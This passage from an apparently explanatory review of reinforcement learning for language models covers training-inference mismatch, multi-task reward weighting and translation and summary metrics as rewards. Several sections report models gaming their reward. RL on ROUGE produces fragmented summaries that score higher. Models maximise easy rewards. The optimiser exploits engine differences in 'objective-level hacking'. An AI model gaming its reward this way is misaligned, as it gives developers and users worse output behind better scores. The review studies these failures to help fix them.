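| Masking whole answers | 31.15% | 36.10% | 68.68% |
| GSPO | 28.90% | 36.47% | 69.23% |
| FP16 | 31.02% | 36.07% | 68.53% |
| CIS | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

CIS had the highest accuracy each time, but by less than a percentage point, and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite its lead over IcePop was smaller than the variation between seeds. The uncorrected runs also improved on the starting models, so the comparison measures accuracy and gives little evidence about preventing collapse. Correcting with the exact ratio, despite its variance, gave higher accuracy than leaving the mismatch uncorrected on two of the three models.

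The rule in the row for masking whole answers is simpler than DeepSeek's. It drops any answer whose combined weight is too high, and it gained little here. Lu, however, reports that the same kind of masking stabilised training and took it past the peak reached before the collapse. Answer length may explain the difference. GSM8K answers averaged about 128 tokens in a sample that Yu and colleagues analysed, so the mismatch had little room to accumulate. Agents that use tools over several turns write far more.

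Some of their variations failed badly. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as CIS but lowered average accuracy on the smallest model to 8.88%. They attribute this drop to the bias falling on low-confidence tokens. Keeping the CIS cap but raising the smallest weights gave 6.01%. These results are puzzling, because the uncorrected run gives every token a weight of 1 and still improved. A poorly chosen correction can probably do more damage than the mismatch.

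### Making the calculations match

Correcting the weights doesn't reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities, but higher precision does. Like BF16, FP16 is a 16-bit format, but it uses three more bits for a number's significant digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, FP16's improvement over using no correction was less than 0.3 percentage points on every model. Higher precision also makes rounding errors less likely to change which experts are chosen, but the two engines can still choose different ones.

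The most thorough remedy is to make the two engines give identical results down to the last bit. VeXact, the inference engine used in the zero-mismatch study, uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine and computes every sum in the same order, whatever the batch size. Lu describes an earlier attempt that moved vLLM's kernels into the training software. Training converged faster and reached higher rewards, but ran about 2.4 times slower.

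Identical kernels also remove noise within a single program. An inference engine that processes the same text twice may give it two different probabilities. According to Lu, the team behind the coding model KAT-Coder found that the variance of this noise was about a hundred times higher in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, and considered the noise the main cause of instability. In their less demanding remedy, the inference engine computes each token's probability eight times, and the average is used as the old policy's probability. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, training stayed stable with this remedy but crashed after 60 to 80 steps with two standard ways of obtaining that probability.

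### Replaying the inference engine's choices

In routing replay, the training engine reuses the experts that the inference engine chose. This deals with the largest differences without changing any kernels. DeepSeek-V3.2 does this, according to Lu. It also records which tokens were available at each step, because inference engines often exclude the least likely tokens. If the excluded tokens have 10% of the probability, every remaining token is about 11% more probable during sampling than the training engine calculates, even with perfect arithmetic.

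The clearest test of replay is the MiniRL study by Zheng and colleagues, in which replay brought no benefit with one update per batch but became necessary with several. A possible reason is that replay distorts the gradient by computing it for a model that uses the recorded experts, which may not be the ones its router would now choose. When the samples are fresh, the two choices rarely differ enough for replay to be worth that distortion. Lu also notes that replay makes it harder for large agent systems to save time by reusing calculations for text that several requests share.

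### Taking smaller steps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, changed the optimiser instead. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Around step 300, the mismatch rose sharply and validation accuracy collapsed. Several importance-sampling corrections prolonged training, but only token-level TIS prevented the collapse, and most of the others ended in a worse one. Switching to FP16 also failed to prevent the collapse.

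A learning rate of $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, but learning was very slow at first. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a signal for when to reduce the learning rate. The number of passes through the data didn't work, since a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed later than one on the full set. Answer length was a better signal. In runs on models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000–4,000 around step 100, long before the collapse.

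The method halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. Each interval is 1.8 times the number of steps before this jump. The first cut came at step 204 for the smaller model and step 160 for the larger one. Both runs then stayed stable, with a small mismatch and a higher peak accuracy than the runs with a constant learning rate.

Watching the length also has a theoretical basis. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient error caused by the mismatch is at most a constant times the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. The factor of 1.8, however, comes from observing these models, so other models may need a different one.

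### The dispute over the cause

The simplest explanation is that the mismatch is a numerical error that ruins the gradient, in which case a run without it should remain stable. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tested this by training the same models with either vLLM or VeXact, which removes the mismatch, as the inference engine. The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither stale samples nor clipping could affect the result. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. The dense Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact.

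This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself, since nothing else differed between the runs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is an optimisation problem rather than a fixed amount of noise, because it grows along with the noise in the gradient and shrinks when updates are smaller. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects. Both findings fit a feedback loop in which the mismatch distorts the updates and the distorted updates increase the mismatch. Identical kernels break this loop by removing the mismatch, and smaller updates weaken it by limiting how much the mismatch grows.

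Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, offer a reason for that growth. Let $X$ be a token's contribution to the objective. Its average over samples from the inference engine is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{infer}}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[X\,\frac{q}{p}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[X] + \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{train}}\!\left(X,\ \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

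because $q/p$ averages to 1 over the training engine's distribution. The covariance is an unintended addition to the objective. It is larger when tokens with a high contribution are more probable in the inference engine than in the training engine, so the optimiser can raise the total by changing how the two engines differ. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the scorer, while here the scorer may be perfect.

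In their runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, TIS improved validation scores and slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it. TIS changes only the weights in the objective, not the arithmetic, so a distorted objective must account for part of the growth. They also found that the mismatch grew faster when the upper clipping limit was 1.2 than when it was 1.24 or 1.28, and conclude that clipping individual tokens distorts the objective too. This evidence is weaker because the upper limit also affects entropy, which could itself influence the mismatch.

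Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that RL optimizes the wrong objective. Users receive answers from the inference engine, but the update improves the policy as the training engine computes it. Suppose an update raises the expected reward of the training engine's policy from 0.50 to 0.53 but lowers that of the inference engine's policy from 0.49 to 0.48. The update is a success by the usual measure, even though it made the model in use worse.

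MIPU first makes an update with truncated importance weights. It then loads the new model weights into the inference engine and estimates whether that engine's policy has fallen behind the training engine's. If it has fallen too far behind, MIPU restores the previous model weights. With FP8 sampling, MIPU had the best average score among the methods tested on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The experiments used FP8 to make the mismatch large, so the benefit in an ordinary BF16 run may be smaller.

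The VeXact study supports parts of both arguments. It compared two ways of getting the old policy's probability for GRPO's ratio. In the first, the training engine recomputes it. Recomputing it shifted the tokens' contributions to the loss by different amounts for positive and negative advantages, a pattern expected from a biased objective but not from uniform noise. The training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered and finally dropped almost to zero. For the first 700 steps, the estimated KL divergence between the old and updated policies stayed close to that of the VeXact run, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

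In the second, the ratio uses the probability recorded by the inference engine, as Qi and colleagues recommend for their own method. With ordinary clipping, the reward still fell to about 0.4, while the run with VeXact stayed near 0.93. To see why, the study checked whether updates moved each token's log-probability in the intended direction, given by the sign of its advantage. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. That is close to what Liang and colleagues describe, though a rate of exactly zero is surprising when all tokens share the same weights.

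The study also tested truncated weights and rejection sampling, which discards samples with extreme mismatch. One combination of existing corrections closely tracked the VeXact run. If that holds for larger models, most developers won't need identical kernels for every run, but they will still need them to determine whether the software caused a collapse.

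## Training on several tasks at once

A general-purpose model has to learn mathematics, programming, conversation and tool use in the same weights. Some research benchmarks, such as GRUE, avoid this difficulty by using a separate model for each task. When one run covers every task, each batch mixes prompts from different tasks, and the training software averages the gradients and applies a single learning rate.

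This average doesn't reflect differences between the tasks. A mathematics verifier gives 0 or 1, while a reward for writing unit tests may be the share of the code that the tests cover. GRPO puts both rewards on the same scale by dividing by the standard deviation, but then a group of coverage scores between 0.30 and 0.34 counts as much as a group of right and wrong answers. The tasks also differ in answer length and difficulty, so a length limit or learning rate that suits one may not suit another.

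Let $g_k$ be the gradient of task $k$'s expected reward. If $K$ tasks have equal shares of the batch, an update with learning rate $\eta$ changes task $j$'s expected reward by about

$$\Delta J_j \approx \frac{\eta}{K}\Big(\|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} g_j^\top g_k\Big)$$

The squared length of a task's own gradient always helps that task. Its dot products with other tasks' gradients are negative when the tasks pull the weights in opposing directions. Researchers call this task interference. Suppose one task's gradient has length 5.7, another's has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.4. The squared length and the dot product add up to about 30 for the first task and −1.3 for the second, so the second task gets worse even though it supplied half of the prompts.

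### Gradients of unequal size

Wu and colleagues measured these differences in GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. One set of runs combined four tasks: programming contest problems, competition mathematics from MATH, financial questions about tables (FinQA), and Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The other combined three mathematics datasets: MATH, the harder DeepScaleR, and a set of basic arithmetic problems. They sampled the tasks with equal probability, so a dataset's size didn't affect how often it was used, and they used the same reward scale for every task.

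Sampling noise inflates the squared length of a batch gradient, so Wu and colleagues split each batch in half and multiplied the two gradient estimates together. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the product. To save computation, they did this only for the model's last attention block.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the mathematics runs, the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other datasets, which makes the norm itself up to $\sqrt{33}$, or about 5.7, times as large. An update moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so a gradient 5.7 times as large moves them as far as a learning rate 5.7 times as high would. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the combined gradient but don't change the tasks' relative contributions. If a developer lowers the learning rate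 to keep the dominant task stable, the model learns the others too slowly.

Wu and colleagues found that the tasks with the largest gradients did not improve the most, so greater gains do not seem to justify the larger gradients. They measured learning gain as the average training reward just after a given step minus the average just before it. Programming had the largest gradients of the four tasks but one of the lowest gains. Among the mathematics datasets, arithmetic still had the largest gradients in the second half of training but improved least.

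Sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, with a minimum share of 10% each, lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell from 62.0% to 60.5% for the four tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% for the mathematics datasets. Programming accuracy rose from 49.2% to 50.7%, but Countdown accuracy fell from 59.0% to 53.0%.

Several simple explanations failed to account for the differences in gradient size between tasks. Larger advantages came with larger gradients within a task, but the same advantage produced very different gradients in different tasks. Average reward showed no consistent pattern across tasks. Prompt length didn't explain the difference, since FinQA had long prompts and large gradients, while arithmetic had the shortest prompts and the largest gradients of its group. Answer length didn't explain it either.

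Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why gradient size is a poor guide to how much a model has left to learn on different tasks. For a sufficiently well-behaved function, the squared gradient divided by the room for improvement lies between two constants that depend on the function's curvature. Within one task, the gradient therefore shrinks as the model approaches its best performance. But the constants differ between tasks, so a task can have a large gradient even when the model has little left to learn on it.

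The measurements show that the imbalance exists, but not how much harm it does. The sampling test gave extra prompts to tasks that already dominated the average, so it was likely to do badly. A more direct test would be to scale the tasks' gradients to equal size and check whether the final model improves.

### More weight for weak tasks

Tasks also differ in how many of their prompts give no gradient because all the sampled answers get the same score. Suppose three tasks each supply 100 prompts, and 70 of the first task's prompts give no gradient, compared with 20 in each of the other two. The first task then supplies only 30 of the 190 useful prompts, or 16% instead of a third. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling refills the batch with useful prompts but leaves the first task's share at about 16%.

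Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, address both the skew and the choice of task weights. Their method, MT-GRPO, gives each task a weight $z_k$, computed from a logit $\xi_k$ with a softmax so that the weights add up to one. After each update, it calculates

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k, \qquad \xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \kappa\, z_k\Big(s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j\Big)$$

where $J_k$ is the task's average reward, $I_k$ is the improvement in its GRPO objective from the last update, and $\kappa$ is a step size. A task whose $s_k$ is below the weighted average gains weight, so the method favours tasks that score badly or have stopped improving.

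The GRPO objective alone isn't enough to identify the weak tasks, because it can be zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right. In a test that used reward alone, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps. A larger $\lambda$ moves the method towards this extreme.

To make the weights take effect, a sampler sets a target number of useful prompts for each task and keeps drawing until it reaches the target or runs out of attempts. It also tracks the share of each task's prompts that give no gradient. If that share is 70%, it starts by drawing about 3.3 times the target number of prompts from that task.

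Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, where the model infers a rule from three examples. The table shows the two parts of the method separately.

| Method | Accuracy on worst task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the sampler and equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |
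| MT-GRPO, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 58.8% | – |

Adaptive weights without the sampler improved the worst task but lowered the average. They gave ARC an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 0.45 of the useful prompts. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from removing prompts without a gradient, which DAPO also does. Each task had 200 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The gap between DAPO and the sampler with equal weights could therefore be due to chance.

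MT-GRPO also did better on the worst task in other experiments. With easy, medium and hard versions of all three tasks, its worst-task accuracy at $\lambda = 1.2$ was 16 points above GRPO's and 6 above DAPO's, though this high setting lowered average accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, ARC and science questions, MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

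### Batch shares and KL penalties for each task

*ASTOR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides the batch by a different rule, giving more of it to tasks that the model can currently learn from and that seem to help the other tasks. A task that the model always fails would gain weight under MT-GRPO but tends to lose its share under ASTOR.

ASTOR gives each task a utility, the sum of two measurements. One is the average reward variance of its prompts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The other is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and those of the other tasks, scaled to run from −1 to 1. With batch size $B$ and temperature $\tau$, the number of prompts for task $k$ is

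$$N_k = B\,\frac{e^{U_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\tau}}$$

With a batch of 128 prompts, a temperature of 1 and task utilities of 2, 0.5, 0 and −1, ASTOR gives the tasks 91, 20, 12 and 5 prompts. Within each task, it prioritizes prompts with varied rewards or recent progress.

Comparing full gradients would take too much computation, so ASTOR first sums them into vectors of about a million numbers. In 92.3% of 480 comparisons, the compressed gradients matched the full ones on whether two tasks reinforced or opposed each other.

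The method also sets a separate KL penalty for each task. Each penalty's coefficient is a base value multiplied by $1 + 0.2\,U_k$, so it ranges from 0.8 to 1.4 times the base. Chen and colleagues use stronger penalties for tasks such as unit tests, where a small change can stop a program from compiling, and weaker ones for tasks with freer wording. The penalty increases with utility to keep the policy from specialising too much in a task that fills most of the batch.

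The ASTOR study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B to predict the inputs and outputs of code and to write programs, unit tests and commit messages (descriptions of changes to a program). On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, unit-test generation conflicted persistently with the other tasks, with gradient similarities below −0.4. Even so, ASTOR's tests covered 32.3% of lines, compared with 30.8% for a model trained only to write unit tests.

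Both parts of ASTOR contributed to programming accuracy on the same model. Giving every task an equal share of the batch reduced the percentage of exercises solved at the first attempt from 41.5% to 34.8%, and using a single KL coefficient for all tasks reduced it to 34.1%. The benchmark has only 135 exercises, so these drops amount to nine and ten exercises.

### Several rewards for one answer

A similar problem occurs within a single task when an answer must meet several requirements, such as a correct result, the right format and a length limit. Developers commonly add up the rewards for these requirements and apply GRPO to the sum.

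Suppose answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 for each requirement they meet. If one answer meets none and another meets one, the rewards are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better answer meets two requirements instead, the rewards are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double to 1, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. Training therefore reinforces the better answer equally in both cases.

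*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The advantages are still −1 and +1 when the better answer meets one requirement, but they are −2 and +2 when it meets both. GDPO then normalises these sums across the batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

The effect is less obvious with more answers. In the table, the third column is the sum that GRPO normalises, and the GDPO advantages are shown before they are normalised across the batch.

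| Reward for correctness | Reward for length | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the correct answer and the two short wrong answers the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct answer a larger one because it is the only answer in the group that earned the correctness reward. GDPO would favour the rarer reward even if it were the less important one. If three answers had been correct and only one short, GDPO would reward meeting the length limit more than being correct.

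Separate normalisation doesn't always preserve the differences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three answers earn only the first reward and the other answer earns only the second. The two sets of normalised rewards are opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every answer gets an advantage of zero, as it does under GRPO. This contradicts the paper's claim that GDPO produces non-zero advantages in this example.

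GDPO still did better than GRPO in the experiments. Over five runs of tool-use training on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, it reached higher rewards for correctness and format. When GRPO's standard deviation was left out, as in Dr. GRPO, correctness improved as much as with GDPO, but the model failed to learn the format. Correctness scores ran from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1, so some of GDPO's advantage may come from putting them on the same scale. On mathematics with a length limit, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. GDPO's accuracy on AIME was up to 6.3% higher with a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model and up to 2.3% higher with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent.

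Neither method guarantees that the policy will optimise for the most important requirement. Liu and colleagues found that a model often maximises an easy reward even when a harder one has a larger weight. Making the easy reward conditional was more effective. For example, if a short answer earns the length reward only when it is also correct, shortening a wrong answer does not increase the reward.

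### Joint, sequential and specialist training

A developer can train on all tasks together, train on one after another, or train separate specialists and combine them. NVIDIA trained its earlier models in separate stages, then switched to joint training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says that joint training is more stable and less prone to reward hacking, and that training in stages often damages some abilities. The paper shows scores on many benchmarks rising steadily during a joint run of the smallest model, Nano. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that RL matched or beat a version with much longer supervised training in every domain tested. These results show that joint RL can improve many abilities at once, but they don't include a comparison with training in stages.

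*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on 21 environments together gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused "severe regressions on other benchmarks". The environments included mathematics, code, safety, chat and agent tasks. NVIDIA removed prompts that the model always answered correctly before RL and ordered the rest by difficulty. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it used a batch size of 8,192, with 16 answers per prompt, to support a large and varied set of environments. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run that also included human preferences, in which each answer went to the verifier or reward model for its environment.

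The experiments in *ASTOR* compare the alternatives directly. The table shows the average of ten scores over the four coding tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.63 | 36.43 |
| Best single specialist, on all tasks | 35.45 | 40.43 |
| Four specialists, each on its own task | 38.13 | 43.29 |
| Specialists merged into one model | 32.42 | 39.21 |
| One task after another | 33.10 | 39.60 |
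| All tasks together | 34.28 | 41.21 |
| ASTOR | 38.65 | 44.29 |

Joint training beat both sequential training and merging, but plain joint training scored lower than the specialists did on their own tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to interference. Shorter training on each task may also have contributed, because the four specialists trained for 400 steps each, or 1,600 in total, while the joint model divided 400 steps among all the tasks. ASTOR slightly exceeded the specialists' average with a quarter of their total steps.

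In sequential training, the objective no longer includes a task once the run moves to the next one, so nothing corrects later updates that damage performance on it. Ramesh and colleagues trained on Countdown, Zebra and ARC in two different orders, with 240 steps for each. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell after each change, by an amount that depended on the order. The best sequential run reached 41.1% on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for MT-GRPO. MT-GRPO also benefits from its weights and sampler, so this difference overstates the effect of joint training alone.

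Training on one task can harm or improve performance on others. In *ASTOR*, RL on commit messages alone lowered the share of programming exercises that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved from 24.4% to 19.3%, but raised Qwen3-8B's share from 38.5% to 40.7%. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also reports gains outside the training domain. It describes five adapters (small sets of extra weights), each trained on a different dataset. The one trained on questions about PDF documents gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, where it read spreadsheets more often than before. The one trained on single-turn requests gained 8.3 points on a test of longer conversations. Nemotron 3.5 Super had already been through joint RL across many domains, which may have made it less likely to lose other abilities than the model in NVIDIA's single-environment tests.

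Distillation is another way to combine specialists. Each specialist writes answers in its own domain, and a single model learns from all of them through supervised training. NVIDIA used a related approach for financial questions in Nemotron 3.5, where teacher models produced verified examples of tool use. The questions went into supervised training or RL, depending on their difficulty. Distillation avoids conflicts between the specialists during RL, but the final model still has to fit all their abilities into the same weights. The merging result in *ASTOR* is weak evidence of how well distillation works, because merging combines the specialists' weights directly, without training on their answers.

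## Translation and summary metrics as rewards

A run with no faults in the training loop can still produce worse text, because the score it maximises is only a proxy for quality. Researchers in translation and summarisation met this problem early because they had automatic metrics that were easy to compute and use as rewards, and they also routinely paid people to rate the output.

### How BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT score a text

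BLEU compares a translation with a human reference translation by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The penalty BP lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

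Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe for children under five" and the output replaces "safe" with "harmless". The output matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of 50. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" also gives a score of 50. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, call such unmatched phrases the grey zone of BLEU, because the metric penalizes a synonym as much as an error that reverses the meaning. They also note that matching n-grams can change places with little effect on the score, so a translation with an odd word order can still score well.

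ROUGE is a family of similar metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report an average of precision (the share of the summary that matches) and recall (the share of the reference that matches). If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the output "mat the on sat cat the" has a perfect ROUGE-1 of 100 because it contains the same words. Its ROUGE-2 is 0 because no pair matches. Its ROUGE-L is 50 because the longest shared sequences, such as "the cat the", cover three of the six words. None of the three metrics measures whether a summary is grammatical or true.

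BLEURT is a neural network that predicts a quality score from the output and the reference. Its developers first trained it on synthetic text to predict several other measures, including BLEU, and then on human ratings of real translations. It can treat "harmless" as close in meaning to "safe", but its mistakes are harder to anticipate. Shu and colleagues constructed two translations that differed only in a basketball player's surname, which was wrong in both, and BLEURT gave them very different scores. They suspect that rare words cause such errors.

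### Why a metric that ranks systems well can fail as a reward

Researchers validate a translation metric by checking whether it ranks existing systems in roughly the same order as people do. Using the metric as a reward pushes the policy toward whatever text scores highest, including kinds of text that none of those systems produced and the validation therefore didn't test.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let a text's score be its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$. If a developer selects texts for their high scores, the share of the gain in score that reflects real quality is

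$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

With $\sigma_Q = 1$ and $\sigma_E = 0.5$, the metric has a correlation of 0.89 with quality, and 80% of any gain in the metric is a real improvement in quality. Scrambled sentences and strings of fragments were rare in the validation data, so the metric's errors on them may be much larger. If $\sigma_E$ rises to 2 for the texts that the model can produce during training, only 20% of the gain is real. A metric can therefore correlate well with quality on ordinary systems and still be a poor reward.

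Even for ordinary systems, a metric's correlation with human judgement can be weak among the best ones, where it matters most. Shu and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2019 competition in which this correlation fell to zero or below for almost all metrics when the comparison included only the few best systems.

### Google's translation system

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) ran the first large test in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They used supervised learning until the models stopped improving, then continued with RL. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall, which removes the incentive to write too much or too little. They used the average reward of 15 sampled translations as the baseline and kept a supervised term in the objective to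 stabilise training.

RL raised the average BLEU score of a single English-to-French model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, it raised the score by about 0.4 on the development data but lowered it slightly on the test data. Google's team then combined eight English-to-French models into an ensemble, which averages their predictions, and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

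| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues give three possible reasons why the ratings didn't rise. The sample was small, the gain of 0.81 BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

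The other rows of the table allow a rough check of the first two reasons. Between the phrase-based system and the neural ensemble, the rating rose by about 0.18 for each BLEU point, so a gain of 0.81 points should have raised it by about 0.14. If the ratings have a standard deviation of around 1, the standard error of a difference between two averages of 500 ratings is about 0.06. The test therefore had a fair chance of detecting a gain of 0.14, but the measured change was −0.02. That makes the third reason more plausible but doesn't rule out a smaller improvement.

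Tuning two decoding settings could also produce part of the BLEU gain from RL. On the French development data, RL added about 1.7 points when the system picked its output by probability alone, but only about 0.8 after the team had tuned the settings, which correct for output length and for untranslated parts of the source. RL had evidently taught the model to cover the whole sentence, which the settings did as well. RL can also raise BLEU slightly even with a constant reward, as the peakiness dispute showed. Google left RL out of its experiments on production data because it thought RL might be improving only the metric.

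### Higher ROUGE and broken sentences

In summarisation, the gap between score and quality was much easier to see. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They started RL from a supervised model, with ROUGE-L as the reward. The baseline was the score of the summary the model wrote by choosing the most likely word at each step. A third version minimised a weighted sum of the RL and supervised losses.

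As a check on the results, five crowd workers rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Supervised and RL | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the worst readability. The drop of 2.6 points on a ten-point scale is too large for the sample to explain.

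One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The RL model's summary begins with two good sentences taken almost word for word from the article, then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with "In" and "And" as separate sentences. This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed version's. Stray words raise the score whenever they occur in the reference, whether or not they form a sentence. The other two summaries read better but contain invented details. In the supervised one, Button visits Azerbaijan, and in the mixed one, he is somebody's team-mate in Bahrain.

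When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed objective scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than reinforcement learning alone but had the best ratings for both readability and relevance. Its supervised term trains the model to predict human-written summaries, which discourages strings of fragments, much as a KL penalty does in later systems. Google's objective also had a supervised term, which may be why its translations stayed as good as before.

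### Better text with a lower score

A rise or fall in a metric doesn't prove that the text has got better or worse. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned four translation systems to raise their BLEURT scores, without using a policy gradient. For each source sentence, the system generated ten candidate translations, and the update widened the gap between the model's scores for the candidates with the highest and lowest BLEURT.

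| Into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Crowd workers compared translations from before and after training for three of the languages. They judged coverage (how much of the meaning was kept) to be better after training in 23% of cases, worse in 17%, and tied in the rest. Their votes on fluency were even. With about 150 comparisons, the difference in coverage is around nine translations and could be due to chance.

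The Japanese result is more informative. A loss of eight BLEU points would normally mean a much worse system, but the workers were almost evenly divided on adequacy (how well the translations kept the meaning). The new translations got 26% of votes, with 29% against. The workers judged mainly by comparison with the reference translation and didn't need to know Japanese, so they could have missed some errors.

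In the same study, systems trained on a smoothed version of BLEU beat the original systems on adequacy in 26% of comparisons and lost in 16%, a wider margin than the BLEURT-trained systems achieved. The samples are too small to rank the two rewards, but the results don't support the view that training on BLEU is useless.

*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger human evaluation. Human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the source, so BLEU computed against their translations rewards systems that do the same. Freitag and colleagues kept the BLEU formula but had the English–German references paraphrased as freely as possible. They then built two systems, one using the choices that raised ordinary BLEU and the other using the choices that raised BLEU against the paraphrases.

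| | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating, 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

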